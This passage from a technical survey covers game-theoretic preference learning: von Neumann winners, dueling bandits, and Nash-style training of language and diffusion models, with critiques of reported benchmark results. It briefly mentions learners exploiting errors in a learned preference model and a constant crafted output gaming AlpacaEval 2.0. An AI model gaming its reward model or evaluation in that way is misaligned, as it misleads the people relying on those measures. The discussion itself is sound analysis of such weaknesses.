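In the example, ProjectedGD uses 3.9 × 10⁹ oracle calls, far fewer than √|Π|, which is about 10²¹. This does not contradict Hazan and Koren's lower bound, which does not apply here because the number of calls is polynomial in K as well as in 1/ε. A game without any structure corresponds to a single context in which every option is a separate action, so K = |Π|. The formula then gives |Π|⁸/ε⁴ calls, which is far worse than writing out the whole matrix.

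The hill-climbing game doesn't fit the contextual setting if each string of 100 bits is treated as a policy that chooses between two actions in each of 100 contexts, with K = 2 and |Π| = 2¹⁰⁰. In a contextual game, the margin between two policies is an average over contexts, and each term depends only on the two actions taken there. The height of a string in the hill-climbing game can depend on all its bits at once. If the height is instead a sum of separate contributions, one per bit, the game does fit, and a learner can maximize the height by choosing the better value of each bit separately.

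Hazan and Koren point out the same exception, that a learner can typically reach low regret in time polynomial in log N when the problem has additional structure, such as linear or convex losses. For the linear case they credit Kalai and Vempala, who popularised follow the perturbed leader, a method that goes back to Hannan. Kalai and Vempala's version requires options in a low-dimensional space and losses that are linear in that space. The policy vectors put contextual duels into that form.

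### What the oracle costs

So far each oracle call has counted as one step, or one second. This is reasonable for some classes. Finding the best decision tree of depth 3 with 20 features doesn't require trying all 10¹⁷ trees, because once the first test is fixed, the two halves of the tree can be optimised separately. A simple search tries each combination of a first, second and third test, which takes 20³ = 8,000 passes over the data. With 1.6 million contexts and ten actions, a computer that does a billion steps per second needs about two minutes per call. At depth 6, with 14 million contexts, the same search takes 64 million passes and over three months per call.

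For many classes, no known method is fast in the worst case. Consider policies that pick a set of yes-or-no features and take action 1 if a context has any of them, and action 0 otherwise. Now take a museum that wants to post as few guards as possible so that every corridor has a guard in the room at one end. This problem is NP-complete, and the oracle could solve it as follows:

1. Make one feature for each room. A policy then amounts to a set of rooms with guards.
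2. For each corridor, add a context that has the features of its two end rooms, and charge 2 for action 0. A policy pays this if it leaves the corridor unguarded.
3. For each room, add a context that has only that room's feature, and charge 1 for action 1. A policy pays this for each guard.

Posting another guard costs less than leaving a corridor unguarded, so the cheapest policy guards every corridor with the fewest guards.

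Finding the winner without the oracle doesn't avoid this difficulty. With only two actions, 0 and 1, let g(x) be the margin of action 1 over action 0 in context x. The margin of policy π over policy ρ is then the average of g(x)(π(x) - ρ(x)). This is the difference between their scores, where the score of π is the average of g(x)π(x), so there are no cycles and a von Neumann winner draws only policies with the highest score. These policies also have the lowest average loss when action 1 has loss -g(x) and action 0 has loss 0. Any two-label classification problem can be put in this form by rescaling its losses, so finding a winner is at least as hard as two-label classification. Similarly, a winner that is approximate to within ε draws policies whose average loss is within ε of the lowest.

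Dudík and colleagues call the oracle an "idealization" and hope that off-the-shelf classification algorithms can replace it. This is plausible, since these algorithms often find good policies on real data even when the problem is intractable in the worst case. But the theorems assume exact answers and don't show how an imperfect classifier's errors would add up over billions of calls.

### Assuming something about the preferences

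Saha and Krishnamurthy avoid the search over policies by assuming that the true preferences are given by a function in a known class F, and replace the classification oracle with a regression oracle. This oracle predicts the margin for a given context and two actions, then receives the result after the duel. Its total squared error must exceed that of the best function in F by at most a known amount R.

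This exchange can make the subroutine much faster. Fitting a linear function by least squares is easy, whereas finding the linear rule that makes the fewest classification mistakes is NP-hard. But the advantage depends on F. For an arbitrary finite class, the method that Saha and Krishnamurthy suggest keeps a weight for every function, so it still requires enumeration, now over the functions in F.

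Their measure of success is best-response regret, which lets the opponent pick a new best reply in every context. Each round adds the margin of that reply to the learner's regret. The even mixture of "always A", "always B" and "always C" has no regret against constant policies, but its best-response regret grows by 2/3 in every round.

The algorithm, MinMaxDB, solves one small problem per round:

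1. A context arrives, and the regression oracle predicts the margin between every pair of actions. This gives a K × K matrix Y.
2. The learner finds probabilities p that satisfy, for every action a, Σ_b Y(a,b)p(b) + 2/(γp(a)) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. It draws two actions independently from p and lets them duel.
4. It gives the result to the oracle.

The sum in step 2 is the margin by which a would beat p if the predictions were right. Without the second term, the condition would only require p to be an approximate winner of the predicted matrix. The second term grows large when p gives a low probability, which forces the learner to keep trying every action. An action that ties with p must have a probability of at least 2/(5K), while one that loses to p by a margin of g needs only 2/(5K + γg). The learner therefore uses few duels on actions that seem bad.

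The number γ determines how much the learner trusts the predictions. Suppose the oracle predicts that a beats both b and c by 0.5 and that b and c tie. The learner must then give b and c a probability of at least about 3% each when γ = 100, and about 0.4% each when γ = 1,000. In the earlier cycle with margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the exact winner satisfies the condition for every γ because all three of its probabilities are large.

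Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that suitable probabilities always exist and can be computed in time polynomial in K. They also show that the best-response regret in a round is at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error of the predictions. So if regret is high, the predictions must have been wrong about pairs that the learner was likely to test, and the oracle will learn from the result. Summing the bound over T rounds and choosing the best γ gives a total regret of at most √(5KTR).

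For a finite class of functions, R is of order ln|F|. With K = 5, R = 100 and a billion rounds, the bound is about 1.6 million, compared with about 14 million for exploring first. For linear functions with d parameters, R is of order d ln(T/d), so the regret bound is of order √(dKT ln(T/d)). But if there is only one context and F has to allow every preference matrix, the bound is of order √(K³T), ignoring logarithms, which is K times larger than necessary.

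If the assumption about F holds, this solves the problem Dudík and colleagues left open, which was to combine fast computation with regret of order √T. The assumption can easily fail. For example, if F contains only matrices that come from giving each action a score, none of them can represent a cycle, so the guarantee no longer applies when preferences do cycle.

Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether a fast method can achieve regret of order √T without the assumption. They explain that the usual techniques for ordinary bandits fail because they estimate the regret of every policy with increasing accuracy. Suppose policy a always beats b and ties with c, while b beats c by a tiny margin. To find out how good c is, the learner has to measure that margin through duels between b and c. Each of these duels adds a constant amount of regret, because a always beats b. Measuring a margin of order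 1/√T takes on the order of T duels, so the regret grows in proportion to T. With ordinary rewards, a learner can test a good option by using it, but testing it in duels may require a bad opponent. This argument only rules out methods that rely on such estimates, so other methods might still succeed.

#### Learning the winner from past comparisons

MinMaxDB chooses which duels to run and solves a new game for each context that arrives. Ma and colleagues avoid both steps by training a model to predict the winner from the context, using recorded comparisons between K agents.

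The records usually cover only a few pairs in each context, which is the main difficulty. A model can predict the missing margins, but its errors carry over to the winner. Ma and colleagues therefore correct each prediction with the actual comparisons. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.2 for a pair that users see in 10% of cases. When the pair doesn't appear, the corrected value stays at 0.2. When it appears and the first agent wins, the value is 0.2 + (1 - 0.2)/0.1 = 8.2. Individual values can be extreme, but their average is the true margin as long as either the prediction or the 10% is right.

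The earlier rule of counting each duel as K² or -K² is the special case in which the model always predicts 0 and every pair has probability 1/K². Good predictions make the corrections smaller. Ma and colleagues prove that errors in the predictions and in the estimated probabilities affect the exploitability of the learned winner only through higher-order terms, such as the product of two small errors. Their result applies to the game with a penalty on concentrated distributions and requires every relevant pair to have some chance of appearing in the records.

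### Decisions in sequence

A robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions in a row, and a judge may compare only the finished attempts. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the learner observes a state and chooses an action, and the two determine the probabilities of the next state. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁹⁹.

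Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two learners, each acting in its own independent copy of the environment. Neither learner sees the other's copy, because a learner that could watch its opponent's attempt could adapt to it, which no policy in the original problem can do. At the end, a judge compares the two attempts, and the result is the payoff. An equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

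If the judge looks only at the final state, existing algorithms can play this game. Each learner runs a method for decision processes whose rewards may change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Its only reward comes at the end of each attempt, and is 1 if its final state wins and 0 if it loses. If the method's regret after T attempts is at most β√T, then 16β²/ε² attempts are enough to find an approximate winner, with a gap of at most ε between the best replies on the two sides. Wang and colleagues show that the computation is efficient when the states and actions are few enough to list, or when the process is linear in known features.

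The structure resembles that of the policy vectors. A policy affects the outcome only through the probability that it ends in each state, so with 100 states the game is bilinear in 100 dimensions, however many policies there are. Against a fixed opponent, each final state has a definite chance of winning, which serves as an ordinary reward. If the transition probabilities are known, the learner can find a best response by working backwards from the last step, without an idealised oracle.

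This advantage disappears if the judge's preferences between whole attempts can be arbitrary. With two actions per step and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, and each could be a string in the hill-climbing game. The preferences can therefore be as unstructured as possible even in a tiny environment. Wang and colleagues' method for this case keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and plans with the most favourable one. Its guarantee limits the number of attempts, under conditions on the models' complexity, but not the planning time.

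#### When preferences come from a score

The same paper also treats the easier case in which each attempt has a hidden score and a larger difference in scores makes the better attempt more likely to win. Ordinary reinforcement learning can be used here, with a program that converts comparisons into rewards. The program keeps all the scoring functions that fit the comparisons so far. If they give nearly the same difference in score between a new attempt and a fixed reference attempt, the program returns that difference as the reward. Otherwise, it sends the two attempts to people to compare. The number of human comparisons depends on how hard the scoring function is to learn, not on how many attempts the learner makes.

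The learner has to know how score differences translate into chances of winning, and even small differences must noticeably change those chances. Suppose that one policy always gives a middling result and another gives a good or a bad result with equal probability. If the better result always wins, comparisons reveal the order of the three results but not whether the middling one is closer to the good one or the bad one, so no number of comparisons can identify the policy with the higher average score. The von Neumann winner avoids this problem because it depends only on how often each policy beats the other, and here the two tie because each wins half the time.

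### Infinite games without long ladders

All these methods rely on knowing how policies produce their results. In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) return to a learner that can only look up payoffs and ask for best responses, and they study which games it can still solve when there are infinitely many options.

The game of naming the higher number has no winner when every whole number is available. When the numbers stop at n - 1, the double oracle method can go through nearly all of them. The cause is a long staircase pattern in the payoffs. When every payoff is 0 or 1, Assos and colleagues measure the pattern's length with the threshold dimension, the largest m for which there are m options and m opponents such that option i scores 1 against opponent j exactly when i is at most j. For other payoffs, they use a version that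 requires the high and low payoffs to differ by at least ε.

Their algorithm is a variant of the double oracle method in which the players take turns:

1. Each player starts with a list that contains one option.
2. The first player may use any option, while the second has to stay with its current list. The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of this game by running multiplicative weights for the second player against best responses by the first. It adds the options that the first player used to that player's list.
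3. The players swap roles and do the same.
4. The algorithm stops when neither player can improve its guaranteed payoff by more than about ε.

Each turn that brings a clear improvement adds a rung to a ladder, because the new mixture does well against everything on the opponent's old list and badly against what the opponent adds next. These rungs are mixtures instead of single options. The algorithm must still stop, because Assos and colleagues prove that a game with no long ladders of single options has no long ladders of mixtures either, although the limit on length is much higher for mixtures.

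The algorithm is guaranteed to finish in finite time, but not quickly. One version of the bound on the number of oracle calls is e^(Cd/ε²), where C is a constant and d is a related dimension. For payoffs of 0 and 1, d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. If C were 1, the bound for d = 1 and ε = 0.1 would already be e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ calls. Assos and colleagues expected exponential growth in the dimension because of Hazan and Koren's lower bound. A class of N options has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N, so a running time polynomial in the dimension would be polynomial in log N, which the lower bound rules out.

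## How close do methods for language models come to it?

A language model has far more actions than a search engine because every possible response to a prompt is an action. If responses are 100 tokens (word pieces) long, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, each prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ actions. Bounds that grow with a power of the number of actions are useless at this size. ProjectedGD would need on the order of 10³⁷⁶⁰ oracle calls, and the regret bound for MinMaxDB becomes informative only after more than 10⁴⁷⁰ rounds.

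The bound for multiplicative weights looks much better. The natural logarithm of 10⁴⁷⁰ is only about 1,080, so some 216,000 rounds of self-play would bring the exploitability down to 0.1. A trained model also has a head start, since it already gives most of its probability to sensible text. If self-play starts from the model's own probabilities, the same proof replaces ln N with ln(1/p), where p is the model's initial probability of the opposing response. After 20,000 rounds, no response that started with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰⁰ would beat the average strategy by more than 0.1. (A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 37% gives the whole response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰.)

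The obstacle is the update, which changes 10⁴⁷⁰ weights per prompt in each round. A network can calculate the probability of any one response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but it doesn't store these weights in a table that can be edited. Methods for language models therefore have to approximate the update by training on a small sample of responses.

### What a single score leaves out

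RLHF usually fits its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Like any scoring method, it cannot represent a cycle. If annotators compare all three pairs in the three-voter example equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any duel.

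Suppose the original model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Because the three responses have equal scores, training would leave these probabilities unchanged, although C beats the model by 0.23. The von Neumann winner would give each response a third of the time.

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 to avoid this limitation. The method replaces the score with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that the first is better. Such a network can represent cycles, but it requires more computation. Ranking eight responses takes eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 calls to the preference model.

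### The penalty and the bias it causes

Like RLHF, Nash learning penalizes moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model before preference training, so it doesn't aim directly for the von Neumann winner. Each player's payoff is its chance of winning, minus τ times its own Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀, plus τ times the opponent's, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution of the penalised game satisfies an equation that Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe as the target of every algorithm in this line of work. In terms of margins, it is

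π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(g(y)/(2τ)) / Z,

where g(y) is the expected margin of response y against π\* itself and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor 2 appears because the payoff counts the chance of winning, which changes half as fast as the margin.

This solution is unique, unlike the von Neumann winner. If π and π′ both satisfied the equation, we could take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) - π′(y) and sum over all responses. The left side would then be the divergence of π from π′ plus that of π′ from π, which is positive unless the policies are identical. The right side would be a multiple of the margin of π - π′ against itself, which is 0 because P(b,a) = -P(a,b), so π and π′ must be the same.

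But the unique solution is generally not a von Neumann winner, because it is biased towards the reference model. The table shows this bias in two small games. In rock-paper-scissors, the reference model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The other game has two responses, one of which always beats the other, and the reference model gives the better one only 1% of the time.

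| Penalty τ | Rock / paper / scissors (%) | Exploitability | Share of the better response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 / 32 / 22 | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 35 / 37 / 28 | 0.07 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 33 / 34 / 32 | 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

The penalty does more damage in the second game, even though that game has no cycle, because the best response has a low initial probability. In general, the equilibrium condition implies that a response y can beat the penalised solution by at most 2τ ln(1/π₀(y)). For a response with an initial probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, this limit is 0.5 when τ = 0.0025, and it rules out nothing when τ = 0.1. Long responses are nearly always this improbable, so even a small penalty can leave the solution highly exploitable.

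Chen and colleagues call the bias unavoidable for methods that rely on such a penalty, which is true if the reference model stays fixed. If the learner instead repeatedly solves the penalised game and makes the solution its new reference model, the model can stop changing only when π\* = π₀. The equation then implies that every response has the same margin against the model. That margin must be 0 because the model's margin against itself is 0, so the model is a von Neumann winner.

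Developers still have a good reason to penalize moving away from a fixed reference model. A preference model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a learner that moves far from that text may find responses that win because the preference model is wrong. Removing the penalty brings the learner closer to the von Neumann winner for the preference model, but may take it further from the von Neumann winner for people's preferences.

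### From a table of weights to sampled responses

For a single prompt, multiplicative weights changes the current model πₜ into

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) × e^(ηgₜ(y)) / Zₜ,

where gₜ(y) is the margin of response y against πₜ. Computing Zₜ exactly would mean adding up 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. Three steps turn this update into a training task that needs only sampled responses and one duel per pair.

1. Write the equation for two responses y and y′, take logarithms and subtract. Zₜ cancels, which leaves

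   log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) - log(πₜ₊₁(y′)/πₜ(y′)) = η(gₜ(y) - gₜ(y′)).

2. Turn the equation into a regression. Let π be the network in training, let f(y) = log(π(y)/πₜ(y)), and draw y and y′ independently from πₜ. Train the network to minimise the average of

   (f(y) - f(y′) - η(gₜ(y) - gₜ(y′)))².

   If the network can represent the exact update, that update brings the average to 0.

3. Replace the unknown margins with the result of one duel. Let y⁺ be the winner and y⁻ the loser, and minimise the average of

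   (f(y⁺) - f(y⁻) - η)².

Step 1 determines how the odds between any two responses should change. Suppose the model gives y twice as often as y′, y beats the model by 0.3, and y′ loses to it by 0.1. These margins differ by 0.4, so with η = ln 2 the odds should rise from 2:1 to about 2.6:1, because 2 × 2^0.4 ≈ 2.64.

Step 3 looks too crude to work, since it sets the same target η for a narrow favourite and a certain winner. It works because a narrow favourite also loses often, and those duels pull in the opposite direction. To see that the two losses agree, let z be 1 if y wins and -1 if it loses. The loss in step 3 is then

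(f(y) - f(y′))² - 2ηz(f(y) - f(y′)) + η².

The average of z for a given pair is P(y,y′). Since y and y′ come from the same distribution and P(y′,y) = -P(y,y′), the average of P(y,y′)(f(y) - f(y′)) is twice the average of gₜ(y)f(y). The middle term in step 2 contains the average of (gₜ(y) - gₜ(y′))(f(y) - f(y′)), which is also twice the average of gₜ(y)f(y) because the margins gₜ average to 0 when πₜ plays itself. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimum. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for several opponents.

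The argument holds only if both responses are fresh, independent samples from the current model, not taken from an old dataset, and if the learner uses every pair, not just those with a clear winner. It also assumes that the network reaches the minimum in every round. Chen and colleagues criticise most earlier methods for needing such an inner optimisation, which takes a lot of computation if run for long and is inaccurate if cut short.

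### The methods of 2023 and 2024

The first neural methods differ mainly in the opponent they use, how they estimate margins and the loss they minimise. Munos and colleagues had the model play against a geometric mixture of the current and reference models, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. This method converges to the solution of the penalised game at a linear rate.

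SPO, which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a single learner that plays itself. It compares each sampled response with other samples from the same model and uses the response's win rate as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. SPPO uses the same win rates in a regression. It raises a response's log-probability in proportion to how far its estimated chance of winning exceeds 1/2, and lowers it if the chance is below 1/2.

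INPO uses the single-duel loss from step 3 and keeps a fixed reference model. Its exact update starts from a geometric mixture of π₀ and πₜ instead of πₜ alone. This changes the loss only by replacing log πₜ(y) with a weighted average of log π₀(y) and log πₜ(y).

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, treats the update as a classification problem. The theoretical version assigns each response a reward equal to its chance of beating the current model, and trains the network to predict how the rewards of two responses compare. The practical version replaces this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on pairs without a separate score model. DPO minimises

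-log(1/(1 + e^(-β(f(y⁺) - f(y⁻))))),

where f(y) is the log-ratio of the trained model to a reference model and β is a constant. Practical DNO resets that reference to the current model in every round and keeps only pairs in which a judge sees a large difference in quality.

This substitution loses the size of the step. The exact update sets a definite target for the change in the log-ratio between two responses. If the same response always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as that change grows, so how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that DNO's theory never requires a target probability close to 1. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so without rescaling, the target probability for a pair is at most 0.73. Rosset and colleagues filter for pairs with large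 rating differences to make the approximation more reasonable, but a large difference in a judge's ratings need not mean a large difference in the chance of winning.

There is also no sharp line between playing the game and training on fresh samples. Repeated DPO is an approximate way of playing the preference game if it uses fresh, unfiltered pairs and resets its reference model to the current model in every round. At the start of each round, its loss and the squared loss in step 3 change the network in the same direction, with each sampled response weighted by its margin against the model. Both stop changing the network when every response ties with the model. To isolate the effect of playing the game, a comparison would have to use equally fresh samples for every method and vary only the reference model or the opponent.

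These methods produced good benchmark scores for their time, but the scores alone were not evidence that the game helped. According to Tsai and colleagues, Rosset and colleagues brought a model with 7 billion parameters to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and INPO reached 42.6% with a model of 8 billion. SimPO, which fits preferences with a score and uses no game, reached 44.7% with a different version of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

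### Direct Nash Optimization in a newer test

Tsai and colleagues reimplemented practical DNO and applied it to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They split about 64,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. For every prompt, the model in training wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. Responses rated at least 5 served as winners, and those rated at least two points lower served as losers. (One point was enough when GPT-4o's own response was the loser.)

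The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent here. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct statistically for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 6.8 |
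| Fine-tuning on highly rated responses | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 37.0 | 7.1 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 9.9 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 18.4 |

The improvement is large, but it could be inflated because GPT-4o supplied example responses, rated the candidates and judged the result, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the 8B model reached 40.1%, which preserves 62% of the gain. GPT-4o still judged the result, however, and the researchers had no record of which model wrote the example responses in that run.

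Longer answers may also explain some of the gain. The average answer grew from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the length correction is valid for such long answers, and they trained each configuration only once.

The most informative result comes from a separate series of runs on Llama. Full DNO reached 43.9%, but only 37.0% without GPT-4o's example responses, the same as DPO on an existing dataset. That match may be a coincidence, since the two runs differed in data and amount of training. But the drop suggests that much of the gain came from learning from a stronger model. GPT-4o's responses aren't part of self-play, since the current model did not produce them.

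To show whether repeated sampling matters, Tsai and colleagues suggest training for the same length of time on only the pairs from the first round, but they did not run this control. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO, which also use fresh samples, ended slightly below the untrained model, but they draw no conclusion from this because they tried only two learning rates for each.

This experiment couldn't show any advantage in handling cycles, because GPT-4o gave every candidate a numerical score and the preferences in each group of six therefore contained none. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test intransitive preferences. They also did not measure exploitability or evaluate the mixture of models from different rounds, to which DNO's convergence guarantee applies.

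Playing that mixture would have required storing only three models, but the guarantee after three rounds would mean little. For a response with an initial probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound on its margin is about 8, and no margin can exceed 1.

### More than two players

Wu and colleagues argue that playing against a single opponent makes training unstable, and they extend the game to several players. Their update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities for each response, then raises the probability of responses that beat the opponents on average. In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, each with an adjustable weight.

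When a judge compares responses in pairs, playing against several opponents changes the method of finding the solution more than the solution itself. Beating several opponents on average is the same as beating a mixture of them. If all players use the same strategy and none can gain by switching, then no strategy beats it, so without a penalty it is a von Neumann winner of the two-player game. Wu and colleagues also define a game in which a judge compares one response with a whole group, and its solution can be different.

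They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SimPO | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Multiplayer version | 57.3 | 52.3 |

The judge did not supply the training preferences, so this evaluation is more independent than the one with GPT-4o in every role. But the differences on AlpacaEval are small. Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of an uncorrected win rate on its 805 prompts at up to 1.9 points, and the game-based methods lead SimPO by only 0.8 to 2.1 points. The lead of 4.2 points over INPO on Arena-Hard is more convincing, but a win rate on that benchmark's 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues also stress that only their method scored above zero on a mathematics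 competition, AIME 2024, but its score of 3.3% amounts to one problem out of 30.

The training preferences also contained no cycles, because they came from a reward model that assigns each response a score. The ability to represent intransitive preferences therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The multiplayer method may train more steadily because it averages over several earlier models.

Wu and colleagues also gave each player its own reward model, to imitate annotators with different standards. The best language model trained this way scored 59.6% on AlpacaEval. But the players' interests are no longer exactly opposed, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies and the result need not be a von Neumann winner of the combined preferences.

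### Responses that the model never tries

With self-play on samples, unlike with a table of weights, the learner gets no information about responses it never produces. In the earlier example, one of two responses always beats the other. If the reference model gives the better response with probability e^(-1/(4τ)), the penalised solution gives it nearly all the time, but the learner has to draw about e^(1/(4τ)) samples before it first sees it. That is about 12 samples for τ = 0.1, 270,000 for τ = 0.02 and 10⁴³ for τ = 0.0025. A smaller penalty reduces the bias of the solution but can make the solution much harder to find.

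*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that INPO has this problem. In a game constructed for the proof, its distance from equilibrium stays above a constant, with high probability, until the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. The paper's remedy, ENPO, makes two changes:

- A second policy, the explorer, supplies some of the responses. The learner chooses it to produce responses on which the current model could still differ most from some other model that fits the data.
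- An extra term in the loss raises the probability of the model's own recent samples, which keeps each update close to the previous model.

The resulting bound has no exponential dependence on 1/τ. But the algorithm must search the whole policy class for the explorer, and the number of samples it draws in round t grows with t³. The experiments therefore use a lighter version, DENPO, which approximates the explorer without this search.

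The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and ran each setting three times. The table gives the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before training, the win rate was 34.8%.

| Step size η compared with the default | INPO (%) | DENPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| 2 × | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| 4 × | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 × | 30.2 | 58.3 |

At the default step size, INPO is slightly ahead. DENPO does better at large step sizes, where INPO's performance collapses, and DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by 4.6 points. Better exploration might explain this advantage, but so could the term that keeps updates small, since stability matters most when steps are large. The comparison changes both at once, and the last two rows also use a weaker penalty.

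XPO, an exploratory form of DPO that does not use a game, reached 47.1%, well below default INPO. Both methods generated new samples in every round, so fresh data alone does not explain the difference. XPO took half its responses from the fixed reference model, while INPO took all of them from the current model, so INPO's samples were closer to the current model's own output. A reward model supplied the feedback here too, so cycles again did not affect the result. The INPO experiment also kept only the 70% of pairs with the largest score differences, which violates the condition under which its loss matches the exact update.

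### Images instead of text

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The probability of a finished image is too hard to calculate, so the method adds noise to the winning and losing images and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. It uses the improvement in accuracy over the earlier models in place of an increase in log-probability.

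For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and five automatic scorers rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner and the one with the worst becomes the loser. Ranking by average position is a Borda count, so any cycle in the scorers' majority preferences disappears before training. The scorers conflict on many prompts, so deciding each pair of images by majority vote instead could have provided a real test of intransitive preferences.

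The experiment does include a useful control for fresh samples. As in INPO, a weight α determines how much the update starts from the original model and how much from the previous one. At α = 1, only the original model counts and the method becomes online DPO, with the same fresh images and the same scorers. The table compares this with the Nash method at α = 1/2. It shows how often the trained model's image scored higher than the original model's, averaged over the five scorers:

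| Model and test prompts | Online DPO (%) | Nash method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 72.0 | 77.0 |

Fresh samples therefore don't explain the last three to five points, though they may explain most of the rest, since online DPO already wins about three quarters of its comparisons. The last few points might not come from the game either. Using the previous model as part of the starting point lets changes accumulate from round to round, much as a weaker penalty would. A comparison with online DPO under a weaker penalty would help test this explanation.

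Scores fell again as α approached 0. At α = 0, the method ignores the original model and plays only against itself, and its exact version is meant to find the unpenalised von Neumann winner. Moving closer to that objective therefore made the images worse, at least as measured by the same five scorers that had selected the training pairs.

Hu and colleagues also found that INPO's squared loss performed worse than a logistic loss like DPO's. They attribute this to how they form pairs, because they always count the better-ranked image as the winner, while in the theory the winner is drawn at random according to the preference probabilities. Taking the best and worst of eight images is a problem because these are no longer two independent samples, but the fixed order is not a problem in itself, since it only turns every margin into 1 or -1.

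### Win rates are not exploitability

All four experiments report how often a model beats fixed opponents or how it scores on fixed tests. A model can do better than another on these measures and still be more exploitable. Suppose a benchmark for rock-paper-scissors uses an opponent that always plays rock. A player who always chooses paper scores 100% and the von Neumann winner only 50%, even though scissors beats the paper player every time.

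Language model benchmarks have a similar weakness. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which a program that always returns the same specially crafted text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A human judge would prefer any opponent that answers the prompts.

One earlier result comes closer to measuring exploitability. The follower that Pásztor and colleagues trained won 59% of its duels against the Nash-trained model without seeing that model's answers, so the leader and follower together are an ordinary policy that turns a prompt into a response. The Nash-trained model's exploitability was therefore at least 2 × 0.59 - 1 = 0.18, if the judge was the preference model it had learned from. Part of this may be the bias from the penalty, and part may be a failure to reach the penalised solution.

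An evaluator can estimate a lower bound on how much an opponent could gain against a model without training a special opponent. For each prompt, the evaluator collects 20 responses from different models and compares each with 25 samples from the model under test. The evaluator then compares the response with the most wins against 25 new samples, so that lucky results in the first set don't inflate its margin. The average margin on the new samples, over many prompts, estimates how much an opponent with those 20 responses could gain. For 100 prompts this takes 52,500 comparisons, less than half of the roughly 126,000 GPT-4o calls in one of Tsai and colleagues' training runs. A low result would not prove that the model is close to a von Neumann winner, because a better response might not be among the 20.
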